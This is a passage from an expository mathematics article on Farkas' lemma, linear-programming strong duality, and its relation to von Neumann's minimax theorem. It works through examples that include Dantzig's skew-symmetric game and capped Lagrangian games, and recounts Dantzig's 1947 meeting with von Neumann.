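- some y ≥ 0 satisfies Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy < 0.

They cannot both be true, because together they would give 0 ≤ yᵀAx ≤ bᵀy < 0. Such a y is therefore a certificate of infeasibility. Its entries are weights that combine the limits into one inequality whose left side cannot be negative and whose right side is negative. In the doubly infeasible example, weighting the limits x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2 by (1, 1) and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1.

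The harder half of the lemma is that an infeasible program always has a certificate. We can prove it with Fourier–Motzkin elimination, the method behind Voorneveld's proof of the minimax theorem. We write the constraint x ≥ 0 as −x ≤ 0 and eliminate all the unknowns. This leaves finitely many inequalities of the form 0 ≤ d, where each d is a number, and the original system has a solution exactly when all of them are true. If it has no solution, some d is negative. Elimination only adds positive multiples of inequalities, so that inequality is a combination of the original ones, with weights y ≥ 0 on Ax ≤ b and r ≥ 0 on −x ≤ 0. The unknowns cancel, so Aᵀy = r ≥ 0, and the right sides add up to bᵀy = d < 0.

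Von Stengel also reproduces a proof that Conforti, Di Summa and Zambelli published in 2007. We remove inequalities, which include x ≥ 0, one at a time while keeping the system infeasible, until removing any one more would make the rest feasible. The remaining inequalities still have no solution if we turn them all into equations, so by linear algebra some combination of the equations reads 0 = −1. Its weights are all positive, because for each inequality some point violates only that one and satisfies the others with equality. The same weights therefore combine the inequalities into 0 ≤ −1. In the example, the equations are x₁ − x₂ = 1 and −x₁ + x₂ = −2, and their sum is 0 = −1.

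Iancu explains the lemma geometrically, for equations Ax = b with x ≥ 0. The nonnegative combinations of the columns of A form a cone. If b lies in this cone, the system has a solution. Otherwise, a flat boundary through the origin has the cone on one side and b strictly on the other, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is the certificate. In the example, adding variables for the unused amounts turns the limits into equations, and the columns of A are (1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cone is the half-plane of points whose coordinates add up to at least 0. The coordinates of b = (1, −2) add up to −1, so b lies outside the cone, and the perpendicular direction is (1, 1).

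Certificates also come out of ordinary calculation. Dantzig's simplex method solves linear programs by moving from one basic feasible solution to a better one. To find out whether a program is feasible, *CSC 445/545 Notes 3.1* loosens every limit by the same amount x₀ and uses the simplex method to make x₀ as small as possible. For the doubly infeasible example, the smallest possible x₀ is 1/2, at the plan (3/2, 0). If s₁ and s₂ are the unused amounts of the loosened limits, the last step of the calculation reads

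x₀ = 1/2 + s₁/2 + s₂/2.

Since s₁ and s₂ cannot be negative, x₀ must be at least 1/2. The coefficients of s₁ and s₂, (1/2, 1/2), are a certificate that the original limits contradict each other. Von Stengel uses the same loosening to derive Farkas' lemma from strong duality. The minimax theorem also implies the lemma, but the proof is longer.

Checking a certificate is far easier than finding one. *The Laplacian $S_{n,n}$ conjecture is true* (2026) uses this to settle a conjecture about the eigenvalues of graphs. Part of the argument shows that certain systems of equations with whole-number coefficients have no nonnegative solution. The paper proves this with whole-number certificates, which a reader can verify by adding and multiplying.

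### Strong duality from Farkas' lemma

Strong duality says that if a program and its dual are both feasible, both have optimal solutions and the two optimal values are equal. The proof, which von Stengel gives in full, turns the search for the two optimal solutions into a single question about feasibility. We look for x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0 that satisfy

- Ax ≤ b,
- −Aᵀy ≤ −c,
- bᵀy − cᵀx ≤ 0.

The first two conditions make x and y feasible. The last requires the bound bᵀy to be at most the plan's value cᵀx. By weak duality, bᵀy is also at least cᵀx, so any solution of the system has cᵀx = bᵀy, and x and y are optimal.

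Suppose the system has no solution, although some plan x̄ is feasible for the program and some ȳ is feasible for the dual. Farkas' lemma then gives nonnegative weights that combine the conditions into a contradiction. Let ŷ be the weights on Ax ≤ b, let x̂ be the weights on −Aᵀy ≤ −c, and let t be the single weight on the last condition. The lemma requires the combined coefficients of x and of y to be nonnegative and the combined right side to be negative:

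- Aᵀŷ ≥ tc,
- Ax̂ ≤ tb,
- bᵀŷ < cᵀx̂.

If t is positive, we divide everything by t. Then x̂/t is a feasible plan and ŷ/t is feasible for the dual, but the bound from ŷ/t is lower than the value of the plan, which contradicts weak duality.

If t = 0, we cannot divide by t. The conditions become Ax̂ ≤ 0, Aᵀŷ ≥ 0 and bᵀŷ < cᵀx̂, so (x̂, ŷ) is an unbounded direction. The last inequality implies that cᵀx̂ > 0 or bᵀŷ < 0.

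Suppose cᵀx̂ is positive. For every positive number k, the plan x̄ + kx̂ is feasible, because it is nonnegative and

A(x̄ + kx̂) = Ax̄ + kAx̂ ≤ b.

The value of the plan x̄ + kx̂ is cᵀx̄ + kcᵀx̂, which grows without limit as k grows. But ȳ is feasible for the dual, so no feasible plan can have a value greater than bᵀȳ.

Suppose instead that bᵀŷ is negative. Then ȳ + kŷ is feasible for the dual for every positive k, because Aᵀ(ȳ + kŷ) ≥ Aᵀȳ ≥ c. Its value, bᵀȳ + kbᵀŷ, falls without limit as k grows, but by weak duality it cannot fall below cᵀx̄.

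Every case leads to a contradiction, so the system has a solution, and strong duality follows. *Duality theory in linear optimization and its extensions* (2024) derives a more general form of strong duality from a more general Farkas' lemma, with a computer-checked proof.

The proof uses the feasibility of both programs only when t = 0. If t is positive, weak duality alone gives the contradiction. In the doubly infeasible example, the weights x̂ = (1, 1), ŷ = (1, 1) and t = 0 prove that the combined system has no solution, because Ax̂ and Aᵀŷ are both zero vectors while bᵀŷ = −1 and cᵀx̂ = 1.

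### Why there is no fifth case

Each of the two programs could be solvable, unbounded or infeasible, which makes nine combinations. Weak duality excludes three of them, because if either program is unbounded, the other must be infeasible. This leaves the four cases above and two others, in which one program is solvable and the other is infeasible.

Farkas' lemma excludes those two. Suppose the dual is infeasible. Applying the lemma to its constraints, written as −Aᵀy ≤ −c, gives some w ≥ 0 with Aw ≤ 0 and cᵀw > 0. If the program has a feasible plan, adding ever larger multiples of w to it keeps it feasible and raises its value without limit. So the program is either unbounded or infeasible. By the same argument, if the program is infeasible and the dual is feasible, the program's certificate y is a direction in which the dual's value falls without limit.

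So to tell whether a linear program has an optimal plan, we only need to know whether it and its dual are feasible. This also gives a second proof, which doesn't use basic solutions, that a feasible program with a bounded objective has an optimal plan. If the dual of such a program were infeasible, the program would be unbounded. The dual is therefore feasible, and by strong duality the program has an optimal plan.

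In each case, two lists of numbers are enough to prove the answer, one for each program. For the four examples they are:

| Program | Evidence about the program | Evidence about the dual |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise x, x ≤ 1 | x = 1 is feasible and worth 1 | y = 1 is feasible and proves the bound 1 |
| Maximise x, −x ≤ 1 | x = 0 is feasible | w = 1 has Aw = −1 and cᵀw = 1, so the dual is infeasible |
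| Maximise x, x ≤ −1 | y = 1 has Aᵀy = 1 and bᵀy = −1, so the program is infeasible | y = 1 is feasible |
| Maximise 2x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2 | y = (1, 1) has Aᵀy = (0, 0) and bᵀy = −1, so the program is infeasible | w = (1, 1) has Aw = (0, 0) and cᵀw = 1, so the dual is infeasible |

As Adler points out, a direction w with Aw ≤ 0 and cᵀw > 0 does not by itself prove that a program is unbounded, because the program might have no feasible plan to start from. The last row of the table is such a case.

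*A Combinatorial Certifying Algorithm for Linear Programming Problems with Gainfree Leontief Substitution* (2023) describes a method for a special class of linear programs that returns evidence of this kind with every answer, so users can check the result without trusting the software. Some zero-sum games also yield such evidence for any linear program.

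## Why does the linear program of a game always have a solution?

A linear program and its dual both have optimal solutions whenever both are feasible. The linear program of a finite game is feasible because any mixed strategy satisfies the constraints if we allow a high enough payment. The dual of one player's program is the other player's program, so the dual is also feasible by the same argument, and the minimax theorem follows from strong duality.

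### The column player's program and its dual

The column player wants the smallest number v to which he can hold his expected payment. For any payoff matrix G with n columns, his program is:

minimise v subject to (Gq)ᵢ ≤ v for every row i, q₁ + … + qₙ = 1 and q ≥ 0.

For the running game, with rows (3, −1) and (−2, 2), the program is:

minimise v subject to 3q₁ − q₂ ≤ v, −2q₁ + 2q₂ ≤ v, q₁ + q₂ = 1 and q ≥ 0.

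To find the dual, we look for lower bounds on v that follow from the constraints. We multiply the two row conditions by nonnegative weights p₁ and p₂ and add them:

p₁(3q₁ − q₂) + p₂(−2q₁ + 2q₂) ≤ (p₁ + p₂)v.

This is a bound on v itself if the weights add up to 1. We then regroup the left side by column:

(3p₁ − 2p₂)q₁ + (−p₁ + 2p₂)q₂ ≤ v.

If both brackets are at least u, the left side is at least u(q₁ + q₂) = u, and so v ≥ u. The search for the best bound of this kind is the dual:

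maximise u subject to 3p₁ − 2p₂ ≥ u, −p₁ + 2p₂ ≥ u, p₁ + p₂ = 1 and p ≥ 0.

This is the row player's program. The weights on the rows are one of her mixed strategies, and the bound they give is the payoff that this strategy guarantees. The weights (1/2, 1/2), which we also found in the elimination proof, make both brackets equal to 1/2.

The easy half of the minimax theorem gives a quick way to check a solution, and this check is weak duality for the two programs. The University of Washington's *Introduction to Game Theory* lecture notes use it to confirm a guessed solution to a version of Morra, an old guessing game. Each player hides a one-dollar or two-dollar coin and guesses which coin the other is hiding. If exactly one guess is right, that player wins the sum of the two coins. Otherwise nobody pays.

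Suppose the first player always guesses the coin that she is not hiding, and hides one dollar with probability 3/5. Her average winnings against the four possible replies are 0, 0, 0 and 1/5, so she wins at least 0 on average. Suppose the second player does the same but hides one dollar with probability 4/7. His average payments are −1/7, 0, 0 and 0, so he pays at most 0 on average. These bounds are equal, so both strategies are optimal. The game is symmetric, so any probability from 4/7 to 3/5 is optimal for either player.

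### Why neither program can fail

The column player's program is feasible for every payoff matrix G, because any mixed strategy q satisfies the constraints when v is the largest entry of G. Each row's expected payoff is a weighted average of the entries in that row, so it is at most v. Similarly, any p together with the smallest entry of G is feasible for the row player's program. In the running game, v = 3 works with any q, and u = −2 works with any p.

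Strong duality then gives optimal solutions q\* and p\* with the same value. That value is both the lowest ceiling the column player can enforce and the best guarantee the row player has, so the two are equal, as the minimax theorem states. We proved strong duality for programs in standard form, and the first section described how to write the program of a game in that form.

The column player cannot lower v below the smallest entry of G, and the row player cannot raise u above the largest, so the common value lies between −2 and 3 in the running game.

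Two features of the program explain this. The first is that v appears in every row condition and may take any value, so raising it loosens all of these conditions at once. If we fix v at 0 in the running game, the conditions become q₂ ≥ 3q₁ and q₂ ≤ q₁, and only q = (0, 0) satisfies them, which is not a mixed strategy. The variable v works like x₀, the amount by which we loosened every limit of a linear program to test its feasibility.

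The second feature is the equation q₁ + … + qₙ = 1, which prevents the column player from scaling up a favourable strategy without limit. Duality exchanges the two features. Because v is unrestricted, the weights p must add up to 1, and because the entries of q add up to 1, the dual has an unrestricted variable u. So the variable that makes one program feasible also keeps the other bounded.

*On the equivalence of semidefinite programming and zero-sum semidefinite games* (2026) describes the same contrast for a larger class of problems. The unknown in a semidefinite program is a positive semidefinite matrix, the matrix counterpart of a nonnegative number. In the corresponding zero-sum games, the players choose such matrices as strategies, and both players always have optimal ones. A semidefinite program may have no optimal solution even if its optimal value is finite. The paper therefore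 has to assume that a semidefinite program and its dual both have optimal solutions, with equal values, to turn them into a game.

### Von Neumann's conversation with Dantzig

Dantzig learned of duality from von Neumann on 3 October 1947, while visiting him at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Dantzig had proposed the simplex method that summer and wanted advice on solving linear programs. In *Reminiscences About the Origins of Linear Programming*, Dantzig (1981) recalls that he began by explaining the Air Force's planning problem, until von Neumann impatiently told him to get to the point. Dantzig then put the problem on the blackboard in under a minute. Von Neumann stood up, said "Oh that!" and lectured for an hour and a half on the mathematical theory of linear programs.

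Dantzig was astonished, because he had searched the literature and found nothing. Von Neumann explained that he had recently finished his book on games with Morgenstern and was conjecturing that the two problems were equivalent, so he could carry over the theory he already had. According to Dantzig, this was the first he had heard of Farkas' lemma or duality.

The details of the meeting depend on Dantzig's memory more than thirty years later. He tells the story again in nearly the same words in *Linear Programming* (2002), so the second account adds little evidence. But Dantzig credited von Neumann much earlier. Brooks and Reny trace the credit to a 1949 paper, in which Dantzig named von Neumann as the first to see that a feasible linear program can solve any finite zero-sum game. They infer that von Neumann explained this construction at the meeting. That is plausible, although Dantzig's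 account of the meeting mentions only the conjecture, Farkas' lemma and duality.

Dantzig proved duality in a report dated 5 January 1948, written to educate his colleagues at the Pentagon. As far as he knew, it was the first rigorous proof, but he did not publish it because he regarded the result as von Neumann's. Albert Tucker, a Princeton mathematician, and his students Harold Kuhn and David Gale were later the first to publish a proof. When Tucker asked Dantzig why he credited von Neumann with duality and not the Princeton group, he replied that von Neumann had been the first to show it to him.

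Von Neumann also promised to think about how to compute solutions, and a few weeks later he proposed an iterative method. Around 1952, Alan Hoffman's group at the US Bureau of Standards compared it with the simplex method on test problems and found the simplex method clearly better.

### The short form

Textbooks often use a shorter linear program for a game, without the variable v. Suppose every entry of the payoff matrix is positive. Then v is positive for every strategy of the column player, and we can divide all his conditions by it. With x = q/v, the row conditions become Gx ≤ 1, where 1 stands for a list of ones. The entries of q add up to 1, so the entries of x add up to 1/v. Making v as small as possible therefore means making this sum as large as possible:

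maximise x₁ + … + xₙ subject to Gx ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.

The running game has negative entries, so we first add 3 to all of them, which only raises the value by 3. The new rows are (6, 2) and (1, 5), and the short form is:

maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to 6x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1, x₁ + 5x₂ ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.

The feasible region has four corners. One is (0, 0), which corresponds to no strategy. Dividing each of the other three by the sum of its entries gives a strategy, and the reciprocal of that sum is the strategy's ceiling in the shifted game.

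| Corner | Sum | Strategy q | Ceiling in the shifted game | Ceiling in G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/6, 0) | 1/6 | (1, 0) | 6 | 3 |
| (0, 1/5) | 1/5 | (0, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| (3/28, 5/28) | 2/7 | (3/8, 5/8) | 7/2 | 1/2 |

The largest sum is 2/7, so the column player's optimal strategy is (3/8, 5/8) and the value of G is 7/2 − 3 = 1/2. The dual problem is to minimise y₁ + y₂ subject to 6y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1, 2y₁ + 5y₂ ≥ 1 and y ≥ 0. Its solution is y = (1/7, 1/7), whose sum is also 2/7, and dividing by the sum gives the row player's optimal strategy, (1/2, 1/2).

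The short form is always feasible, because x = 0 satisfies every condition. But it can be unbounded if we skip the shift. The payoff matrix of Matching Pennies has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and its short form is:

maximise x₁ + x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1, −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0.

The point (k, k) is feasible for every positive k, and its sum is 2k, so there is no maximum. The dual requires y₁ − y₂ to be at least 1 and at most −1, so it is infeasible. The game still has a solution, in which both players mix evenly and the value is 0. The program fails because it was derived by dividing by v, and the optimal v is 0. If we add 2 to every entry, the rows become (3, 1) and (1, 3). The maximum is then 1/2, at x = (1/4, 1/4), so the new game has value 2 and the original has value 2 − 2 = 0.

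Adler, Bullinger and Vazirani (2024), in *A Generalization of von Neumann's Reduction from the Assignment Problem to Zero-Sum Games*, show that the short form has an optimal solution if the value of the game is positive and is unbounded if the value is 0 or negative. Let p\* and q\* be optimal strategies and v\* the value. If v\* is positive, then q\*/v\* is feasible for the short form and p\*/v\* for its dual. The entries of each vector sum to 1/v\*, so both are optimal by weak duality. If v\* is not positive, then Gq\* ≤ 0, so every positive multiple of q\* is feasible and the sum of its entries can grow without limit.

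So a matrix with some negative entries does not always need a shift. The running game has value 1/2, and its short form works without one, with the solution (3/4, 5/4), whose entries sum to 2. We usually don't know the sign of the value before we solve the game, but we can easily check whether all the entries are positive. A lecture handout from Harvard University gives the short form for positive matrices only, and Princeton University's published code for two-player zero-sum games adds a constant to every entry if any entry is negative.

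An unbounded short form still gives some information about the game. In Matching Pennies the sum grows without limit along the direction (1, 1), and scaling this direction to (1/2, 1/2) gives the optimal strategy. When the value is negative, scaling doesn't always give an optimal strategy. Subtracting 1 from every entry of the running game gives the rows (2, −2) and (−3, 1) and the value −1/2. Here the sum also grows without limit along (1, 1), but the strategy (1/2, 1/2) holds the row player only to 0. The direction therefore proves only that the value is at most 0.

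### A linear program as a game

We can also start from a linear program and read it as a game. One player, the planner, chooses a plan x ≥ 0. Her opponent chooses a list y ≥ 0 with one number for each limit. He then pays her

cᵀx + yᵀ(b − Ax).

Mathematicians call this expression the Lagrangian of the program. The University of Washington's *Games and Duality* explains it in terms of a market. The opponent sets a price yᵢ for each limited resource. The planner may use more of a resource than she has if she buys the excess at that price, and she sells whatever she leaves unused at the same price. Her payoff is the value of the plan plus the net proceeds from these trades.

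Suppose the planner has to choose first. If her plan x exceeds limit i, the corresponding entry of b − Ax is negative, so the opponent can lower her payoff without bound by raising the price yᵢ. If her plan satisfies every limit, the unused amounts can only earn her money, so the opponent's best choice is to set all the prices to 0, and she gets cᵀx. Her problem is therefore to maximise cᵀx over the feasible plans, which is the original linear program.

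If the opponent chooses first, we can rearrange the payoff as

bᵀy + (c − Aᵀy)ᵀx.

If some entry of c − Aᵀy is positive, the planner can make her payoff as large as she likes by raising the matching entry of x. Otherwise Aᵀy ≥ c, so x = 0 is a best choice and she gets bᵀy. The opponent therefore minimizes bᵀy over y ≥ 0 with Aᵀy ≥ c, which is the dual program. The max-min value of the game is the optimal value of the original program, and the min-max value is the optimal value of the dual. A pair (x, y) is an equilibrium exactly when x is optimal for the original program and y is optimal for the dual.

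Consider again the program of maximising x₁ + x₂ subject to x₂ − x₁ ≤ 1, x₁ + 6x₂ ≤ 15 and 4x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10, with the optimal plan (3, 2) and the dual solution (0, 1/5, 1/5). At these prices the payoff is

x₁ + x₂ + (15 − x₁ − 6x₂)/5 + (10 − 4x₁ + x₂)/5 = 5

for every x, because the terms with x₁ and x₂ cancel. The plan (10, 10) is worth 20, but the planner has to spend 11 on the second resource and 4 on the third, which leaves 5. If she chooses (3, 2), the payoff is 5 + 2y₁ whatever the other two prices are, so the opponent cannot push it below 5. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

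These prices don't lead the planner to the best plan, since all plans give her the same payoff and she therefore has infinitely many best replies. *Games and Duality* shows that an optimal plan is always among her best replies to the optimal prices, so if she has only one best reply, it must be the optimal plan.

The same construction turns the linear program of a matrix game back into the game. In the column player's program, let pᵢ be the price on the condition (Gq)ᵢ ≤ v. The payoff is

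v + pᵀ(Gq − v1) = pᵀGq + v(1 − p₁ − … − pₘ),

where m is the number of rows. The column player chooses v, and he can push the payoff down without limit unless the prices add up to 1. So the row player has to choose prices that form a mixed strategy, and the payoff is then the expected payoff pᵀGq.

Some current methods for very large linear programs search for an equilibrium of this game. *From GPUs to RRAMs* (2025) explains that keeping every step inside the feasible region usually takes a lot of computation. The Lagrangian moves the constraints into the payoff, so each variable only has to stay within its own bounds, which a computer can check one variable at a time. The primal-dual hybrid gradient method then adjusts x and y in turn, with small steps that raise the payoff on one player's turn and lower it on the other's. *Accelerating a Linear Programming Algorithm on AMD GPUs* (2025)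 uses this method on graphics processors.

The game of a linear program satisfies every hypothesis of Sion's minimax theorem except boundedness. The nonnegative vectors form a closed convex set. The payoff is affine (linear plus a constant) in x for fixed y and in y for fixed x, so it is continuous, concave in x and convex in y. But the set is unbounded, because the planner may choose arbitrarily large amounts and her opponent arbitrarily large prices.

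### Capping the variables

We can restore boundedness by capping every variable, in the program and in the dual, at some number K. The resulting game is equivalent to a finite one. With a single variable x between 0 and K, each choice of x is a weighted average of 0 and K, and its payoff is the same weighted average of the payoffs at 0 and K, so choosing x is the same as mixing the pure strategies 0 and K. With several variables, the pure strategies are the lists in which every entry is 0 or K. By the minimax theorem for matrix games, every capped program therefore has a value and an equilibrium.

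The table shows the three programs with one variable and one limit from the classification of linear programs. The matrices are for K = 2, with rows for x = 0 and x = 2 and columns for y = 0 and y = 2.

| Maximise x subject to | Payoff | First row | Second row | Value for K = 2 | Value for any K ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 1 | x + y − xy | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| −x ≤ 1 | x + y + xy | (0, 2) | (2, 8) | 2 | K |
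| x ≤ −1 | x − y − xy | (0, −2) | (2, −4) | −2 | −K |

The first program is solvable. Its matrix is the Matching Pennies matrix with 1 added to every entry. Both players mix evenly, which means x = 1 and y = 1, the optimal solutions of the program and its dual.

The second program is unbounded. The planner chooses x = K, and the opponent chooses y = 0 because the constraint −x ≤ 1 always has slack, so any positive y would raise the payoff. The value of the game is K, which grows without limit as we raise the cap.

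The third program is infeasible. The planner can do no better than x = 0, which still exceeds the limit of −1 by 1, so the opponent charges her the highest price he can, K. The value falls without limit as we raise the cap. The condition K ≥ 1 matters because a lower price would not deter her from choosing x = K.

The doubly infeasible example is to maximise 2x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2. The payoff is

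2x₁ − x₂ + y₁(1 − x₁ + x₂) + y₂(−2 + x₁ − x₂).

Let K be the cap on the planner's variables and L the cap on the opponent's prices, with K ≥ 2 and L ≥ 1. If the planner chooses (K, K − 2), she satisfies the second limit exactly and exceeds the first by 1. Her payoff is K + 2 − y₁, which is at least K + 2 − L. If the opponent chooses (L, L − 1), the payoff is x₁ + 2 − L, which is at most K + 2 − L. Since the two bounds are equal, the value of the game is K + 2 − L.

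When the caps are equal, the value is 2, however large they are. It is 92 if K = 100 and L = 10, and −88 if K = 10 and L = 100. We can hold the value at any number we like by raising both caps together and keeping a suitable difference between them. If we remove the cap on prices first, the value falls to −∞, and if we remove the cap on plans first, it rises to +∞.

Without any caps, these two extremes are the two values of the game. No plan is feasible, so against any plan the opponent can choose prices that make the payoff as low as he likes, and the max-min value is −∞. No y is feasible for the dual, so against any prices the planner can choose a plan that makes the payoff as high as she likes, and the min-max value is +∞. When only one of the two programs is infeasible, the two values are equal. Both are +∞ if the program is unbounded and −∞ if its dual is.

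The constant value of 2 shows that a program can have no solution even if the value of the capped game converges as the caps grow, so we have to check the equilibrium strategies x and y. If x is feasible for the program and y is feasible for the dual, both are optimal. When x is feasible, the opponent's best reply is y = 0, so x guarantees the planner exactly cᵀx. When y is feasible, the planner's best reply is x = 0, so y limits her to exactly bᵀy. In an equilibrium these two amounts are equal, so cᵀx = bᵀy. In the doubly infeasible example, the plan (K, K − 2) violates the first limit for every K, so it is never feasible.

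Conversely, suppose the program and its dual have optimal solutions x\* and y\*, and K is larger than every entry of both. Then x\* and y\* are still an equilibrium of the capped game, because a cap only removes options. Every other equilibrium of the capped game also solves the program and its dual. Let x̂ be the planner's strategy in such an equilibrium. Optimal strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable, so y\* is a best reply to x̂. If x̂ exceeded some limit, the opponent could do better than y\* by raising the price on that limit, which is possible because y\* is below the cap. So x̂ is feasible. The same reasoning with the players exchanged shows that every equilibrium choice of y is feasible for the dual.

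A cap K that is too small can make a solvable program look like one with no solution. Maximising x subject to x ≤ 1,000 has the optimal solution x = 1,000, and the dual has the solution y = 1. With K = 10, however, the equilibrium is x = 10 and y = 0, with value 10. The unbounded program of maximising x subject to −x ≤ 1 gives the same result with this cap. Even K = 1,000 is too small, because y = 0 is then still one of the opponent's optimal choices but is not feasible for the dual. For any K above 1,000, the only equilibrium is x = 1,000 and y = 1.

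## Does the minimax theorem prove linear programming duality?

The minimax theorem does prove linear programming duality, but the complete derivation is longer than the one Dantzig published in 1951. Dantzig's derivation turns any linear program into a single zero-sum game without capping the variables. It leaves one case open, and the usual way of closing that case assumes a result as strong as duality. The other direction is easier. Strong duality quickly yields the minimax theorem because the linear program of a game and its dual are always feasible.

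All true theorems are logically equivalent, so von Stengel asks whether one theorem can be used to prove another, typically by applying it to a different matrix. Such a proof may use ordinary algebra but should not rely on Farkas' lemma, because that lemma implies strong duality without any game.

### Dantzig's game

For a linear program with data A, b and c, Dantzig's game D has the payoff matrix

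| D | y | x | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | A | −b |
| **x** | −Aᵀ | 0 | c |
| **t** | bᵀ | −cᵀ | 0 |

Each player has one pure strategy for each constraint of the program, one for each variable, and one extra. A mixed strategy z = (y, x, t) lists their probabilities in that order.

The two players face the same game, because Dᵀ = −D. For any z, the number zᵀDz equals its own transpose, −zᵀDz, so it is 0. The row player therefore cannot guarantee herself more than 0, because the column player can copy her mixed strategy. Likewise, he cannot hold her below 0, because she can copy his. By the minimax theorem, the most she can guarantee equals the least he can hold her to, so the value of D is 0 and the column player has a strategy z with Dz ≤ 0. The same z is optimal for the row player, since zᵀD = −(Dz)ᵀ ≥ 0.

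Block by block, Dz ≤ 0 means

- Ax ≤ tb,
- Aᵀy ≥ tc,
- bᵀy ≤ cᵀx.

If t is positive, dividing by t shows that x/t is feasible for the program, y/t is feasible for the dual, and the bound from y/t is at most the value of x/t. By weak duality, both are optimal.

Suppose instead that the last entry of Dz, which is bᵀy − cᵀx, is negative. Then t = 0, because otherwise x/t and y/t would violate weak duality. The first two conditions become Ax ≤ 0 and Aᵀy ≥ 0, so (x, y) is an unbounded direction, and the program or its dual is infeasible.

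In the remaining case, t and the last entry of Dz are both 0, and we cannot tell from z whether the program has a solution.

The first two outcomes occur in the small programs from the classification. For the problem of maximising x subject to x ≤ 1, the rows of D are (0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). This is rock, paper, scissors. Its only optimal strategy is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which gives the optimal solutions x/t = 1 and y/t = 1.

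If the constraint is −x ≤ 1, the rows of D are (0, −1, −1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). The second pure strategy, z = (0, 1, 0), never loses and is the only optimal strategy. The last entry of Dz is −1, so the corresponding direction, x = 1 and y = 0, proves that the dual is infeasible.

In the doubly infeasible example, we maximise 2x₁ − x₂ subject to x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ −2. Every optimal strategy of D has t = 0, x₁ = x₂ and y₁ = y₂, and the last entry of Dz is always −1/2. The strategy with x = (1/2, 1/2) and y = (0, 0) proves only that the dual is infeasible, while the one with x = (0, 0) and y = (1/2, 1/2) proves only that the program itself is infeasible. Setting all four entries to 1/4 proves both.

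### The case without an answer

Consider the program of maximising x₂ subject to x₂ ≤ 1, with x₁ and x₂ nonnegative. The variable x₁ appears neither in the limit nor in the objective. The game is

| D | y | x₁ | x₂ | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **x₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₂** | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **t** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

This game is rock, paper, scissors with a fourth option that always draws. The condition Dz ≤ 0 requires x₂ ≤ t ≤ y ≤ x₂, so the probabilities x₂, t and y are equal. If a is their common value, the optimal strategies are (a, 1 − 3a, a, a) for every a from 0 to 1/3.

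| a | Optimal strategy (y, x₁, x₂, t) | Plan x/t | Dual solution y/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | (1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1/4 | (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| 1/100 | (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) | (97, 1) | 1 |
| 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | none | none |

Every positive a gives an optimal plan. The strategy in the last row puts all its weight on x₁, so t = 0 and every entry of Dz is 0. The same strategy is optimal if we replace the limit with −x₂ ≤ 1, which makes the program unbounded, or with x₂ ≤ −1, which makes it infeasible. So finding this strategy doesn't tell us whether the program has an optimal plan, is unbounded, or is infeasible.

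The table also shows how this happens. The optimal plans (x₁, 1) are unbounded, but the probabilities in a strategy always add up to 1. As x₁ grows, every other entry in the matching strategy has to shrink, and in the limit t is 0. Brooks and Reny pointed out this mismatch between unbounded solutions and bounded strategies.

The same explanation holds whenever the program and its dual are both solvable. Let z = (y, x, 0) be an optimal strategy with bᵀy = cᵀx. Neither program is unbounded, so cᵀx cannot be positive and bᵀy cannot be negative, and since they are equal, both are 0. Adding positive multiples of x to an optimal plan and of y to an optimal dual solution therefore produces infinitely many optimal solutions.

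Altering the program slightly to make its solution unique does not always solve the problem. Von Stengel notes that adding εx₁ to the objective makes this program unbounded. The altered game therefore has no optimal strategy with t > 0, although the original program has optimal plans.

Subtracting εx₁ works here because (0, 1) is then the only optimal plan. But such a penalty can also make an unbounded program solvable. If the objective were x₁/100 + x₂, the program would be unbounded, and subtracting x₁/50 would give it an optimal plan. We would have to know how small ε must be for each program. Von Stengel concludes that no obvious alteration makes Dantzig's proof work in general.

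### Why the usual repair is circular

Adler (2013), in *The equivalence of linear programs and zero-sum games*, notes that Dantzig mentioned the gap in his 1951 paper, as did Gale, Kuhn and Tucker in a paper in the same volume. Adler also quotes Dantzig's warning in *Linear Programming and Extensions* (1963) that a solution of the game with t = 0 does not necessarily mean that the program has no optimal solution. According to De Loera, Goaoc and colleagues (2017), in *The discrete yet ubiquitous theorems of Carathéodory, Helly, Sperner, Tucker, and Tverberg*, Dantzig dealt with the open case separately, using Farkas' lemma.

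Later authors considered the question settled. In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa stated that if the last entry of Dz is 0 for every optimal strategy z, then some optimal strategy has t > 0. This would fill the gap, since D would always have an informative optimal strategy. The statement is true and consistent with the example above, but von Stengel notes that Luce and Raiffa gave neither a proof nor a reference.

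Adler found that textbooks typically use a version of Farkas' lemma to prove that the minimax theorem implies linear programming duality. He writes that this amounts to "a tautology", since the lemma gives strong duality directly. Dimou calls Dantzig's result an "almost equivalence" of the two theorems.

Von Stengel also objects that Luce and Raiffa's statement, even if someone proved it another way, would already imply Farkas' lemma. To see this, take any A and b and set c = 0. Suppose D has an optimal strategy z = (y, x, t) in which either t is positive or the last entry of Dz is negative. With c = 0, the three conditions are Ax ≤ tb, Aᵀy ≥ 0 and bᵀy ≤ 0.

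- If t is positive, x/t satisfies Ax ≤ b.
- If t is 0, the last entry, bᵀy, is negative, so y is a certificate that Ax ≤ b has no nonnegative solution.

These are the two alternatives of Farkas' lemma, so anyone who assumes the statement can prove duality from the lemma, without the argument about the game's value.

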